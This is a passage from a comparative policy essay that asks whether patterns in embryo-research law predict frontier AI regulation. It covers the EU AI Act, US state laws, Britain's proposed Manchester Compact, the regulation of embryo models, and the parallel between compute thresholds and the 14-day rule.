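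Secular critics asked in 1990 why a neutral state should adopt a Christian view of the embryo. That objection has much less force against the requests on AI, because a voter needs no religious belief to want a person held responsible for a machine's mistakes. But the same fact weakens the churches' claim to a special contribution. Cantú told the bishops that the Church has 2,000 years of wisdom that Silicon Valley cannot engineer, but trade unions, consumer groups and children's charities have asked for many of the same protections, often with draft legal wording.

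## Do the embryo patterns forecast national AI rules?

Religion could influence AI law even though nobody can trace a clause to a church. If its influence works slowly, through constitutions, parties and habits of lawmaking, countries may regulate AI much as they regulated embryos, regardless of what bishops are lobbying for. Enough governments have now written AI rules, or publicly postponed them, to test this prediction.

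### Six predictions

Each prediction needs a reason, because it could come true for some other reason. Comparisons across many countries found that religion and church–state ties explain embryo law less well than people expect, so these predictions use the crudest version of the pattern, which is also the one people usually cite.

- Countries with a Catholic majority will be stricter than others, because their legislators and voters take Church teaching into account. Most of the governments that tried to stop EU stem cell funding in 2005 represented such countries.
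- Countries that put human dignity at the centre of their constitutions will be the first to prohibit things, as Germany was in 1990 and France in 1994.
- Britain will appoint an expert inquiry and then create a licensing body, because its ministers like to hand moral disputes to appointed experts.
- The US Congress will deadlock and the states will go their own ways, because neither side can accept a compromise.
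- States where religious jurists hold official power will be permissive, because the jurists see no religious objection to the research.
- New rules will grow out of whatever law a country already applied to the nearest subject, as stem cell rules grew out of laws on assisted reproduction.

One prediction on the list concerns earlier law rather than religion. Earlier law was the best predictor of stem cell rules, so leaving it out would make the forecast an unfair test of the embryo record.

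### The rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act bans a short list of uses, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and regulates general-purpose models in a separate chapter. Companies that build the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Those duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

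In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), was that the EU's standards bodies had twice failed to deliver technical standards on time. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU only gained time. The omnibus did not delay the duties on frontier models. It also banned offering AI that makes sexual images of children, or of anyone without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

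Italy was the first EU country to pass a general AI law of its own. Law 132 of September 2025 requires a parent's consent before a child under fourteen uses AI, and leaves medical and judicial decisions to doctors and judges. Anyone who harms a person by spreading deceptive AI-made images or recordings of them without consent can go to prison for one to five years. But under Article 3, the law adds no duties on AI systems or general-purpose models beyond the EU's, so a frontier developer faces no stricter duties on its models in Italy than in Sweden.

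In the United States, the states have acted before the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within fifteen days. New York's RAISE Act, which requires reports within 72 hours, takes effect in January 2027, as does Illinois's SB 315. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' guide *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the Illinois law's one real novelty is that, from 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year. Only Illinois's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

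Congress has passed no frontier AI law, and the Trump administration has tried to block state AI laws without one. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's, which dealt mainly with discrimination by AI, where the two conflicted. Neither the order nor the policy statement is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on the original.

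Britain has no frontier AI statute either. In a September 2026 written answer, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers repeated that they prefer existing regulators to oversee most AI at the point of use. The AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, tests frontier models, but only when companies cooperate.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires safety measures for the largest models and labels on AI-made content. But the highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Japan's 2025 law has no fines, but it lets the government investigate and give advice. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before releasing chatbots to the public that could influence opinion. It also controls what content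 the chatbots may produce.

Israel has left AI to existing regulators and preferred guidance to binding rules, under a December 2023 policy written by its innovation and justice ministries. Saudi Arabia has published AI ethical principles. In April 2025 its communications regulator proposed a law to attract foreign data centres by letting some operate under the laws of their home countries.

### The scores

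| Prediction | What had happened by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Catholic-majority countries are stricter | EU members share one set of rules for frontier models, and Italy's own law adds none | Wrong |
| Dignity-based constitutions prohibit first | The EU banned several uses in 2025 and cited dignity, but did not ban frontier models | Right for the predicted reason on uses, wrong on models |
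| Britain appoints an inquiry, then a licensing body | An expert institute without legal powers, and no licences | Wrong so far |
| Congress deadlocks and states go their own ways | No federal statute, and three similar state laws | Right for another reason |
| Jurist-led states are permissive | Light rules in Israel and Saudi Arabia | Right for another reason |
| New rules grow out of earlier law | The EU adapted product safety law, and Britain relies on existing regulators | Right for the predicted reason |

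The dignity prediction did better than one might expect. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights opens with an article on dignity that closely follows the one in Germany's constitution, and the AI Act's preamble cites respect for dignity as a reason for its bans, which include some kinds of social scoring. But places without such a constitution have banned similar things. A 2025 Texas law, for example, forbids government agencies to score citizens in this way. And the German parliament used dignity to forbid embryo research itself, while the EU used it only to forbid certain uses of AI, and no government has made it a crime to train a frontier model.

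Light AI rules in jurist-led states are weak evidence that the embryo patterns forecast AI law. Japan's rules are as light as Israel's, and religious jurists have no official power in Japan. Rabbis and muftis could have objected to AI but mostly had no reason to, and ministries and investors would probably have chosen light rules anyway.

The influence of earlier law was also easy to predict, since drafters usually build on existing rules. It does explain some odd features of AI law. The EU treats risky AI systems a little like lifts or toys, requiring conformity checks before sale, because it already regulated products that way.

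### One statute for twenty-seven countries

Church–state arrangements in the EU range from Denmark's established church to French separation. Greece also gives religious law a small place in state law by allowing Muslims in Thrace to take family disputes to a mufti. Member states' rules on embryos range from prison sentences to public funding, but they all apply the same chapter of the EU's AI Act to frontier AI. There are therefore no differences in their core rules on frontier AI for church–state arrangements to explain.

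The EU's legal powers explain this uniformity. The EU can harmonise rules for goods and services that cross borders, and it used that power for AI. It never had the power to tell Germany or Belgium what to do with embryos, so the EU-level disputes were about grants and patents. The Commission itself enforces the chapter on general-purpose models, so national governments can't enforce it differently.

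Without a shared statute, though, governments with different religious traditions might have written quite different AI laws, and the bargaining over the Act is the best evidence of what they wanted. Reuters reported that in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for the models underlying general-purpose AI and proposed codes of conduct instead. All three had once banned embryo research, two of them on grounds of dignity, but they were among the members asking for looser AI rules. France and Germany had promising AI companies of their own, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

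Christian Democrats changed sides in a similar way. They governed Germany when it banned embryo research, but in June 2023 their group in the European Parliament tried unsuccessfully to add exceptions to a proposed ban on live facial recognition, so that police could search for missing children and terrorists. A party's religious origins evidently do not make it strict about every technology that raises moral questions.

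### What differs inside the EU

EU countries still differ in their criminal law and in how they enforce older laws. Italy has been the most aggressive. In February 2023, its data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika out of concern for children and emotionally fragile people. At the end of March, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, which took ChatGPT offline there for about a month. No other EU country did the same at the time.

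This is weak evidence for the Catholic prediction, because the Italian authority relied on EU data protection law, which applies equally in Lutheran Denmark. Ireland, also mainly Catholic, hosts the European headquarters of several American technology companies, and privacy campaigners have long accused its regulator of being too lenient with them. Commercial interest explains the difference between Italy and Ireland better than religion does.

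Criminal law doesn't follow religion either. In May 2024, secular France made it a crime to share deceptive AI-made images of people without their consent. Italy did the same more than a year later, though with heavier penalties. The gap will narrow because an EU directive on violence against women requires every member state to criminalise sexual deepfakes by June 2027.

### Two American patchworks

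As with embryos, the United States has no national AI statute, and the states have acted alone. But the states moved in opposite directions on embryos. Louisiana declared them legal persons, while Californian voters approved borrowing billions to pay for stem cell research. On frontier AI, the states that have acted copied one another. Another law firm's analysis, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), finds that Illinois closely tracked the definitions and thresholds in the Californian and New York laws. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the result an "emerging patchwork". That is a fair description for a company that must now meet three reporting deadlines and one audit rule, but the laws are nearly the same.

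Republicans and Democrats do not divide over AI as they did over embryos. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey found that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Illinois's AI safety bill passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework in Search of a Governance* (2026). In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, Senator Mary Edly-Allen presented it as a bipartisan safeguard against a "preventable catastrophe". In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a clause that would have discouraged states from regulating AI.

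Disagreement over whether a federal AI law should override state laws has held up its passage, but the two sides can compromise on this. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported that a bipartisan House draft in June 2026 proposed to override state AI laws for three years. The bill that followed in July, the FRONTIER Act, was narrower. It would require risk plans, incident reports and outside audits, and would stop states from adding their own duties for developers in those areas. In November one of its Democratic sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed keeping stricter state laws and overriding only weaker ones. Opponents and supporters of embryo research never came this close to agreeing on a national law.

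None of this has yet produced a statute. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September that none of the 11 had reached a vote of the full House, and Democrats take control of that chamber in January. If Congress does pass something like the FRONTIER Act, the deadlock prediction, which has held so far, will be wrong because legislators could bargain over AI in a way they could not over embryos.

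### Britain: a compact before a bill

Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful AI models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described a bill that officials were then drafting, but no bill has reached Parliament. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in British AI law. Ministers cannot demand access to a model before its release, require a company to report incidents, or stop a dangerous model. The committee also noted that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator.

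Britain's embryo law went through a similar stage between 1985 and 1990, when a voluntary authority with no legal power oversaw laboratories. If ministers turn the institute into a regulator by the end of the decade, the British prediction will look more accurate than it does now. But the prediction also depends on a committee like Warnock's, and no government has asked a group of outsiders to recommend what the law on AI should be.

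In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a general AI law with duties in proportion to risk. Lord Alton, who chaired the committee when its inquiry began in 2025, is a Catholic peer who has opposed embryo research for decades and led the attempt in the Lords to delay the stem cell regulations in 2001. He is one of the clearest personal links between the debates over embryo research and AI, but nothing in the proposal depends on Catholic teaching. The government replied in November by stressing the role of existing regulators.

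On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave MPs a different answer. He wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit that November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims. Humans must be able to tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI must serve the public good. Asked about a British bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

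Burnham said that a letter from the AI Security Institute had influenced him. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces a passage he read aloud, in which the institute's experts warned that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, while stressing their uncertainty. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked whether the companies would accept the four principles. Burnham said that some people in the industry had told him governments needed to intervene.

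Britain could have passed a modest law while it negotiated an agreement. A country can set conditions for selling in its own market, as the EU, South Korea and Illinois have done, and Illinois has less than a fifth of Britain's population. There is still a sound argument for seeking an agreement first, because most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies, which the Commons committee described as outside Britain's jurisdiction. Waiting makes more sense if ministers fear that companies would leave Britain or withhold products from it.

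The United States may refuse Burnham's proposal. Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker" at the United Nations in September, hours after Trump told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. The White House worries that limits on American companies would help Chinese ones. But Burnham is asking for less than the Holy See did in the cloning talks, and governments that disagree about whether anyone should build such systems could still agree to report incidents.

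The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, and Britain, Israel, the United States and the EU signed it on the first day. Britain never signed the Council's biomedicine convention, which conflicts with British embryo law. The AI treaty commits governments to respect human dignity, but none of its clauses conflicts as directly with British practice, and it leaves each government much freedom over how to deal with private companies.

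### Explanations that do better than religion

Market size helps to explain how strict a government can be. The EU has about 450 million consumers, so few companies will leave to avoid a fine. South Korea has about 50 million people, and its fines are too small to matter much to a large company. Japan has a large, rich market but no fines, so a government that could impose strict rules may still not want them.

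The evidence on whether domestic AI companies deter regulation is mixed. French and German resistance in 2023 suggests that governments protect promising firms, but California, home to most of the leading American developers, still regulated them before any other state. Its governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. The industry's presence there seems to have softened the law but not prevented it.

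Security rivalry with China accounts for much of the US federal government's reluctance to regulate AI. It doesn't explain China's own policy, since China is in the same rivalry but controls chatbots before release more tightly than any Western government does. Chinese officials have a political reason to care what chatbots tell people about the Communist Party, and they regulated online speech long before AI.

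Legal tradition is the weakest predictor. Britain, a common law country, passed a detailed licensing statute for embryos but has none for frontier AI. France and Japan both have civil codes, but France enforces the EU's AI rules while Japan offers advice. Competence, markets and home industry together explain most of the differences. Too few countries have frontier AI laws yet to estimate how much each factor matters, and the embryo comparisons had the same problem.

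### Where the old pattern could still appear

The embryo pattern may have failed to predict AI law so far because lawmakers writing AI rules have not taken up a question like what an embryo is. The pattern would be visible if legislators in the same party began to split by denomination on AI votes, or if countries with strict embryo laws took one side of an AI dispute and countries with liberal ones took the other. It would most likely appear in disputes about what an AI system or an embryo is.

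AI personhood is the clearest example. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, the two states with the largest shares of Latter-day Saints, passed laws against giving AI legal personhood. The same laws cover animals and natural features such as land and water, so their sponsors were at least as worried about environmentalists who want legal rights for rivers as they were about AI. An Ohio bill proposed in 2025 would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marrying. If the question becomes serious, the churches will probably argue for a narrower definition of a person, after arguing for a broader one that included embryos. Some secular people might then defend the rights of machines.

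Laws on companion chatbots have come more quickly, without any visible religious divide. California passed a law in October 2025 requiring companies to have a plan for users who talk about suicide, and New York has a similar one. China's internet regulator published draft rules that December to stop people becoming dependent on chatbots that imitate a human personality. Officials in California, Italy and China all reacted to the danger to vulnerable users. A religious objection might apply even to a happy adult's romance with a machine.

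Pope Leo can raise such objections directly with legislators. In August 2026 he spoke to the International Catholic Legislators Network, a group of Catholic politicians from many countries, about the need for "robust legal frameworks" on AI, according to Hengesbaugh's *How Pope Leo's encyclical letter could influence emerging global AI regulation*. Hengesbaugh, a lawyer who advises companies on data law, thinks the encyclical may influence AI law because many of its readers are legislators and judges. No legislator is known to have turned the address into a bill, so the network is so far only a possible route for the pope's influence. If members copied the address's wording into bills in several countries, researchers could trace that influence.

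AI that helps choose embryos would involve both embryo law and AI law. Some clinics already use software to rank embryos from images, and some American companies estimate an embryo's chances of later disease from its genes. A bishop who rejects any selection among embryos can reject these tools under existing teaching. Germany allows genetic testing of embryos only to avoid serious inherited disease or a failed pregnancy, and Britain only for conditions its regulator has approved, while American clinics face no federal limit. If parliaments take up the software, they will probably divide much as they did before, because the dispute will be almost entirely about the embryo.

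## Did moral arguments make oversight coherent and enforceable?

Embryo law is a weak guide to which governments regulate AI strictly. It may be a better guide to which kinds of rule work, because some embryo statutes have been in force for more than thirty years, and judges, inspectors and scientists have had time to find their weak points. Moral framing shaped most of these statutes. Five tests cover most of what coherent and enforceable oversight requires:

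- An outsider can tell whether somebody has done the forbidden thing.
- Some public body can enter the laboratory, read its records and punish what it finds.
- Public and private laboratories follow the same rules.
- The rule has survived court cases and techniques that its drafters did not foresee.
- Scientists and patients cannot easily escape the rule by going abroad.

| Country | Can outsiders see a breach? | Who inspects? | Same rules for public and private work? | Has the rule lasted? | Hard to avoid abroad? |
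|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes | A dedicated authority | Yes | Yes for cloning, no for embryo models | Partly |
| Germany | Partly | Nobody routinely; police act on reports | Yes | Yes | No |
| France | Yes | A dedicated agency | Yes | No, Parliament replaced the ban | Partly |
| Italy | Yes | Health authorities, in clinics | Yes | The research ban yes, most treatment rules no | No |
| United States | Partly | NIH, for its own grants | No | Yes | No |
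| Israel | Partly | Committees that review permits | Yes | Yes, through renewals | Partly |

These entries are judgements, and a stricter assessor could rate several lower. Germany gets only "partly" for visible breaches because its Act punishes fertilising an egg for the wrong purpose, and looking at a fertilised egg doesn't reveal why it was fertilised. American courts took until 2011 to settle whether the words "are destroyed" covered work on stem cells.

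Every country struggles to enforce its rules across borders. In 2016 the New York doctor John Zhang announced the birth of a baby after a mitochondrial donation that he had completed in Mexico, beyond the reach of American rules. Italy's Law 40 forbids scientists to destroy embryos for their stem cells but not to import such cells, and Elena Cattaneo's laboratory in Milan has long worked with imported ones. Until 2008 German scientists could fear prosecution at home for joining foreign projects that used stem cells newer than German law allowed, but the Bundestag then limited the Stem Cell Act to work inside Germany. Moral argument does not explain most of these problems, since tax law is also hard to enforce across borders.

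### Inspectors and prosecutors

Britain has the fullest enforcement record. The HFEA must visit every licensed clinic every two years, and a committee separate from the inspectors decides on its licence. HFEA's *The fertility sector 2024/25* (2025) counts 141 licensed centres, 19 of them licensed for research. Inspectors made 88 visits that year and found 131 breaches, six of them critical. The year before, the HFEA suspended one clinic's licence. The Progress Educational Trust (PET) identifies the clinic as Homerton in London, where the first incident of the most serious grade since 2019–20 had occurred.

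Nearly all of this concerns fertility treatment. The published count of breaches leaves out centres that only do research, so outsiders can learn little from it about how well scientists follow the 14-day rule. No one is known to have been prosecuted for breaking it. But nobody had come close to the limit until 2016, when two teams kept embryos alive for twelve or thirteen days.

Inspection has its own failures. In January 2007 the HFEA searched London clinics run by the IVF doctor Mohamed Taranissi, and the High Court later ruled the warrants unlawful. Lord Winston told the Lords in June 2026 that his closest colleague, the embryologist Kate Hardy, had given up embryo research after a harsh inspection report (Hansard). In the HFEA's own survey, a quarter of the clinics that replied did not agree that its findings were accurate and clearly presented.

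Police and prosecutors enforce Germany's Embryo Protection Act, as the country has no embryo inspectorate. They usually rely on someone reporting an offence, because there is no victim to complain. The best-known case began when the Berlin gynaecologist Matthias Bloechle reported himself in 2006. He had tested embryos for couples who carried genetic disorders and transferred only the unaffected ones, and he wanted the courts to decide whether that was a crime. In July 2010 the Federal Court of Justice upheld his acquittal, reasoning that he had acted in order to start a pregnancy. The Bundestag then passed rules on embryo testing in 2011.

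Defenders of the Act can fairly argue that it hardly needs inspectors in universities, because scientists gain little from embryo research they cannot publish or win grants for, and there is no known case of a German laboratory doing any. The argument is weaker for private clinics, because their daily work never appears in journals, and prosecutors might never have heard of Bloechle if he had kept quiet.

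American enforcement depends on federal funding. In the mid-1990s the geneticist Mark Hughes, who had NIH support at Georgetown University, tested DNA from embryos for inherited disease. NIH decided that this broke the ban on federal funding of embryo research and ended its support, and Hughes continued the work in Detroit with private money. NIH could detect the breach, but it could punish it only by withdrawing its own funding.

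France's Agence de la biomédecine licenses and inspects embryo research, and a scientist who works without a licence risks seven years in prison. Since 2013, licences have been available to scientists who meet the conditions, so they have less reason to hide their work than they would under a ban.

### What moral argument contributed

Ordinary health law protects patients, and a five-day-old embryo in a private laboratory is not one, so a government concerned only with safety would have had little reason to regulate what private scientists did with it. People in Britain, Germany, France and Italy argued that some things done to embryos are wrong no matter who does them, and all four countries wrote rules that apply to everyone.

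In the United States, opponents of abortion and embryo research instead told Congress that taxpayers should not have to pay for what they regard as killing. This moral argument is about complicity, so it doesn't apply to a laboratory that takes no public money. Its success led the United States to treat public and private work differently, although the courts and the division of powers would have made a national ban difficult anyway.

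Moral argument also gave lawmakers a reason to set a limit. An older embryo in a dish endangers nobody, so a safety regulator would have had no grounds for choosing fourteen days or any other number. In a June 2026 briefing, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics attributes the success and longevity of the British Act to the ethical foundations that Warnock's report gave it. An ethics council is likely to favour that explanation, but Britain's record partly supports it. MPs voted on embryo research in 1990, 2000 and 2008, and took the liberal side each time.

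However, a law's longevity is an uncertain measure of its quality. The German Act and the American budget rider have also lasted about thirty years, and few people admire both. Politicians avoid reopening laws on subjects that lose them votes, so a poor rule can survive as easily as a good one. In 2023 the HFEA proposed changes to the British Act, but according to an opinion article in PoliticsHome, the government had still not formally replied.

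### What it left out

Parliament focused on the embryo partly at the expense of the woman having treatment. Baroness Nargund, a fertility doctor who sits on the HFEA's board, told the Lords in the June debate, "The Act was built around the embryo and the future child." The Act does not expressly mention patient safety, which limits what the HFEA can do about clinics that sell extra treatments with no proven benefit. Baroness Gerada, a GP, described clinics offering women "embryo glue", immune therapies and acupuncture while reminding them that time was short.

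The HFEA's clearest measurable success is in safety. Twins and triplets are riskier for mothers and babies, and Nargund credited the authority's work with clinics for cutting multiple births from about 30 per cent of IVF births in the 1990s to 3 per cent now. Defenders of moral argument can fairly say that the licensing system behind this success existed only because Parliament had worried about embryos. Critics can say that a law written to protect patients would have reduced multiple births sooner and would have covered the online companies that the HFEA cannot regulate.

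Moral argument also left gaps in the law where neither side would accept a partial win. The United States, for example, has no federal ban on cloning babies. Many legislators also defined an embryo by how embryos were made at the time, through the fertilisation of an egg. Scientists have since found ways to make something similar without an egg or sperm.

### Embryo models: a worked example

An embryo model starts as a cluster of stem cells, which under the right conditions divide, specialise and arrange themselves much as the cells of an early embryo do. The stem cells may come from an embryo or from reprogrammed skin or blood cells. Scientists first made such models from mouse cells in 2018 and from human cells in 2021, according to *Advocating distinct regulatory paths for embryos and embryo-like structures* (Cave, 2025). Some models imitate one part of the body, such as a piece of trunk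 with a developing spinal cord, at the stage an embryo reaches about 28 days after fertilisation. Others imitate the whole embryo. Blastoids, for example, resemble an embryo at about five days, and in 2023 Jacob Hanna's team in Israel described a model resembling one at fourteen days.

Embryo models let scientists watch stages of pregnancy that are normally hidden in the womb, and test whether a drug would harm an embryo. They cannot yet develop into a fetus. In 2023, Chinese researchers put blastoids made from monkey cells into eight monkeys. Three showed early signs of pregnancy, which soon ended.

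British law defines an embryo, almost circularly, as a live human embryo, including an egg that is being fertilised or undergoing any other process that can produce an embryo. An embryo model isn't made from an egg, so on the usual reading it isn't an embryo. Scientists therefore don't need an HFEA licence to make one, and the 14-day limit doesn't apply. The law controls the cells used to make a model more closely than the model itself. Cave explains that scientists must deposit embryonic stem cell lines in the UK Stem Cell Bank, whose steering committee approves research on them.

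In 2003 the Law Lords read the 1990 Act as covering cloned embryos, a kind of embryo that Parliament had not known could be made. That reading may not extend to embryo models, because a cloned embryo could in principle become a child and there is no sign that a model could. Emma Cave, a law professor at Durham, set out in an article for PET how the law might one day cover a more advanced model. The HFEA could adopt a broader definition of an embryo, a court could decide that the ordinary meaning of the word includes the model, or ministers could change the definition by regulations. She thinks any of these could come too late to prevent unethical research or so early that it stops useful work.

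Definitions based on what an entity can do hold up better against new techniques, but they have drawbacks. Australian law treats any human entity with the potential to develop as far as the primitive streak as an embryo, however scientists made it. When a team at Monash University produced blastoids from skin cells, the regulator decided that they were embryos and that work on them needed a licence. The law therefore leaves no gap for blastoids, but scientists have to follow embryo rules for structures that fall apart within days.

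In Britain, scientists and campaigners acted before Parliament did. In July 2024 PET and Cambridge Reproduction, a university research network, published a voluntary code of practice based partly on a public dialogue held the year before. The code proposed a register of projects and an oversight committee that would set a time limit for each project. It forbids transferring an embryo model into a womb.

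The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Human stem cell-based embryo models* followed that November. The Guardian had asked for a panel like Warnock's to find an ethical consensus, and the council hoped to contribute to that consensus. Cave chaired its working group of lawyers, scientists and bioethicists, which, unlike Warnock's committee, included no theologian. The group wanted Parliament to state that models are not embryos and to make it an offence to transfer a model to a human or animal womb. Its "red lines" were that nobody should develop a model that can feel pain or is aware, or try to find out whether a model could grow to term outside the body.

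Another red line rules out imitating a late-stage embryo that scientists have genetically altered so that it cannot feel pain. Without it, a scientist could satisfy the rule on pain by removing the capacity for pain. The extra rule implies that people object to more than pain. The group heard that models tend to worry people more as they become more human-like, but it could not say at what point a model becomes too human.

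The red lines on pain and awareness would be harder to enforce than Warnock's fixed number of days, because nobody has an agreed test for awareness in a clump of cells. The working group recognised this and asked the oversight committee to set case-by-case limits for now and to work towards a "clear, enforceable and proportionate" upper limit. A limit in days would also work less well for embryo models, because they do not start at fertilisation and may skip stages or develop at a different pace.

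Progress since then has been slow. Cave (2025) reports in *Next steps for the regulation of stem cell-based embryo models* that a health minister, regulators, funders and scientists met in mid-2025 and agreed to establish the voluntary code first and plan formal rules later. In 2026 the government announced a Regulating for Growth Bill that would create regulatory "sandboxes", in which regulators relax or adapt some rules while closely supervising a new technology. Cave, again writing for PET, welcomed this for embryo models but noted that no specific legal framework yet governs them in Britain. Baroness Deech told the Lords that models "may verge on becoming real human embryos" and asked for a separate way of regulating them.

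Since 2021, France has required scientists to declare research that creates embryo models to the Agence de la biomédecine, which can object. In 2023 the agency's advisers proposed limiting models to the equivalent of 28 days of development. *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) considers what the next revision of the bioethics law might change for models. Scientists are still debating what makes a model matter morally. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) introduces an ethical framework by the biologist Naomi Moris and colleagues.

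Church teaching has a similar difficulty. *Donum Vitae* dated the start of a new human life to the fusion of egg and sperm, which does not happen when scientists build an embryo model. The Holy See later treated cloned embryos as human embryos even though cloning involves no sperm, so it has already had to look beyond fertilisation once.

### Fourteen days and 10<sup>25</sup> operations

The EU's threshold for frontier AI resembles the 14-day rule. In both cases, legislators worried about a property they could not measure directly, so they chose a checkable number that roughly correlates with it. Warnock's committee could not agree when an embryo gains moral status, and EU legislators could not list every dangerous ability a model might have.

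The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the most advanced capabilities, and so poses a "systemic risk", if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. It may then argue that its model is less capable than presumed, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold on other evidence. The threshold therefore determines whether the developer or the Commission has to justify its position, whereas a scientist who keeps an embryo for fifteen days has committed a crime whatever the reasons.

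Engineers can estimate training operations with simple arithmetic. A language model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusts internal numbers called parameters. Each token costs about six operations for each parameter in use. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 37 billion parameters for each one:

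6 × (3.7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.48 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>

V3 was trained with a third of the computation set as the EU threshold, yet it performed about as well on many tests as OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations by outside estimates, twice the threshold.

The 14-day rule stopped almost nothing in 1990 and now stops a good deal, because scientists have become better at keeping embryos alive. But an embryo at fourteen days still has whatever moral status it had in 1984. The same number of computing operations, by contrast, produces a more capable model each year, because developers find better methods. A fixed compute threshold therefore misses more and more models that are as capable as those it once covered. It also covers more companies as chips become cheaper, including some that are well behind the leaders.

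A compute threshold therefore needs revising more often than a limit on days, and legislators allowed for this. The Commission can change the EU figure without a new Act. California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>, and its law requires state officials to review the definition every year from 2027. Only an Act of Parliament can change Britain's limit on embryo research, which protects the limit from lobbying but means that any change must wait for parliamentary time.

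AI regulators have one advantage over Warnock, because testers can find out whether a model helps people attack computer networks, while no experiment will show whether a two-week-old embryo has moral status. Regulators can therefore use a compute threshold to choose which models to test, then give the test results more weight than the threshold. But tests can miss abilities, and they cannot settle how much risk of a disaster is acceptable.

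### Licences, safety plans and incident reports

A British scientist who wants to experiment on an embryo must first persuade a committee that the project is necessary. A licence lasts a few years, after which the scientist must apply again. In July 2026 the HFEA renewed a licence in Coventry for three years after considering an inspector's report, according to the decisions listed on its *Fertility Trends* page.

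Frontier AI laws mostly work in the opposite order. The developer writes and publishes its own safety plan and releases its model, and the authorities act afterwards if it breaks the plan or hides an incident. In California and New York, no official has to approve the plan before release. Companies can therefore move faster, and regulators need less expertise. But a company can make its plan easier to follow by promising less.

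The HFEA can withdraw a licence but cannot issue fines. Fines are available under American state laws on frontier AI, which do not require a licence. The EU comes closest to having both powers, since the Commission can fine a developer and order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

Incident reporting is the part of British practice that transfers most easily to AI. Clinics reported 792 incidents to the HFEA in 2024–25, 36 per cent more than the year before, and HFEA's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) gives 961 for the following year. The HFEA welcomed the 2024–25 increase, suggesting that clinics had become more diligent about reporting after two serious cases. If reports about AI models rise similarly after January 2027, when two more state laws take effect, the models may not have become more dangerous. A company that reports nothing should therefore worry regulators more than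 one that reports a lot.

Licensing itself is harder to copy for AI. The HFEA has 88 staff to oversee Britain's 19 licensed research centres, all under British law, and more than a hundred clinics. Every research embryo comes from patients who gave consent, so its origin is on record. An AI licensing authority would have few companies to oversee, since only a small number train frontier models. But most of those companies are based in other countries and are much richer than any laboratory the HFEA inspects, and their products reach users everywhere. Anyone can also copy a model once its parameters are public, while an embryo stays in its incubator.

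Frontier AI companies also have less reason to be open. Embryo scientists want to publish, so other scientists would notice a forbidden experiment, but an AI company can train a model and use it internally for months without telling anyone. The chips and electricity needed for training are harder to hide, so an AI licensing authority would probably have to monitor data centres, much as the HFEA monitors clinics.

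### Calls for a Warnock committee on AI

Several people have proposed that Britain should regulate AI the way it regulated embryo research. In *AI Needs You* (2024), Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, argued that Warnock's committee gave scientists political, moral and legal clarity, which encouraged investment in British life sciences instead of driving it away. The committee did provide clarity, but its economic effect is harder to establish. Britain was strong in biomedical research before 1990, and Fink traced most of the gap in stem cell innovation between rich countries to causes that predate their embryo laws.

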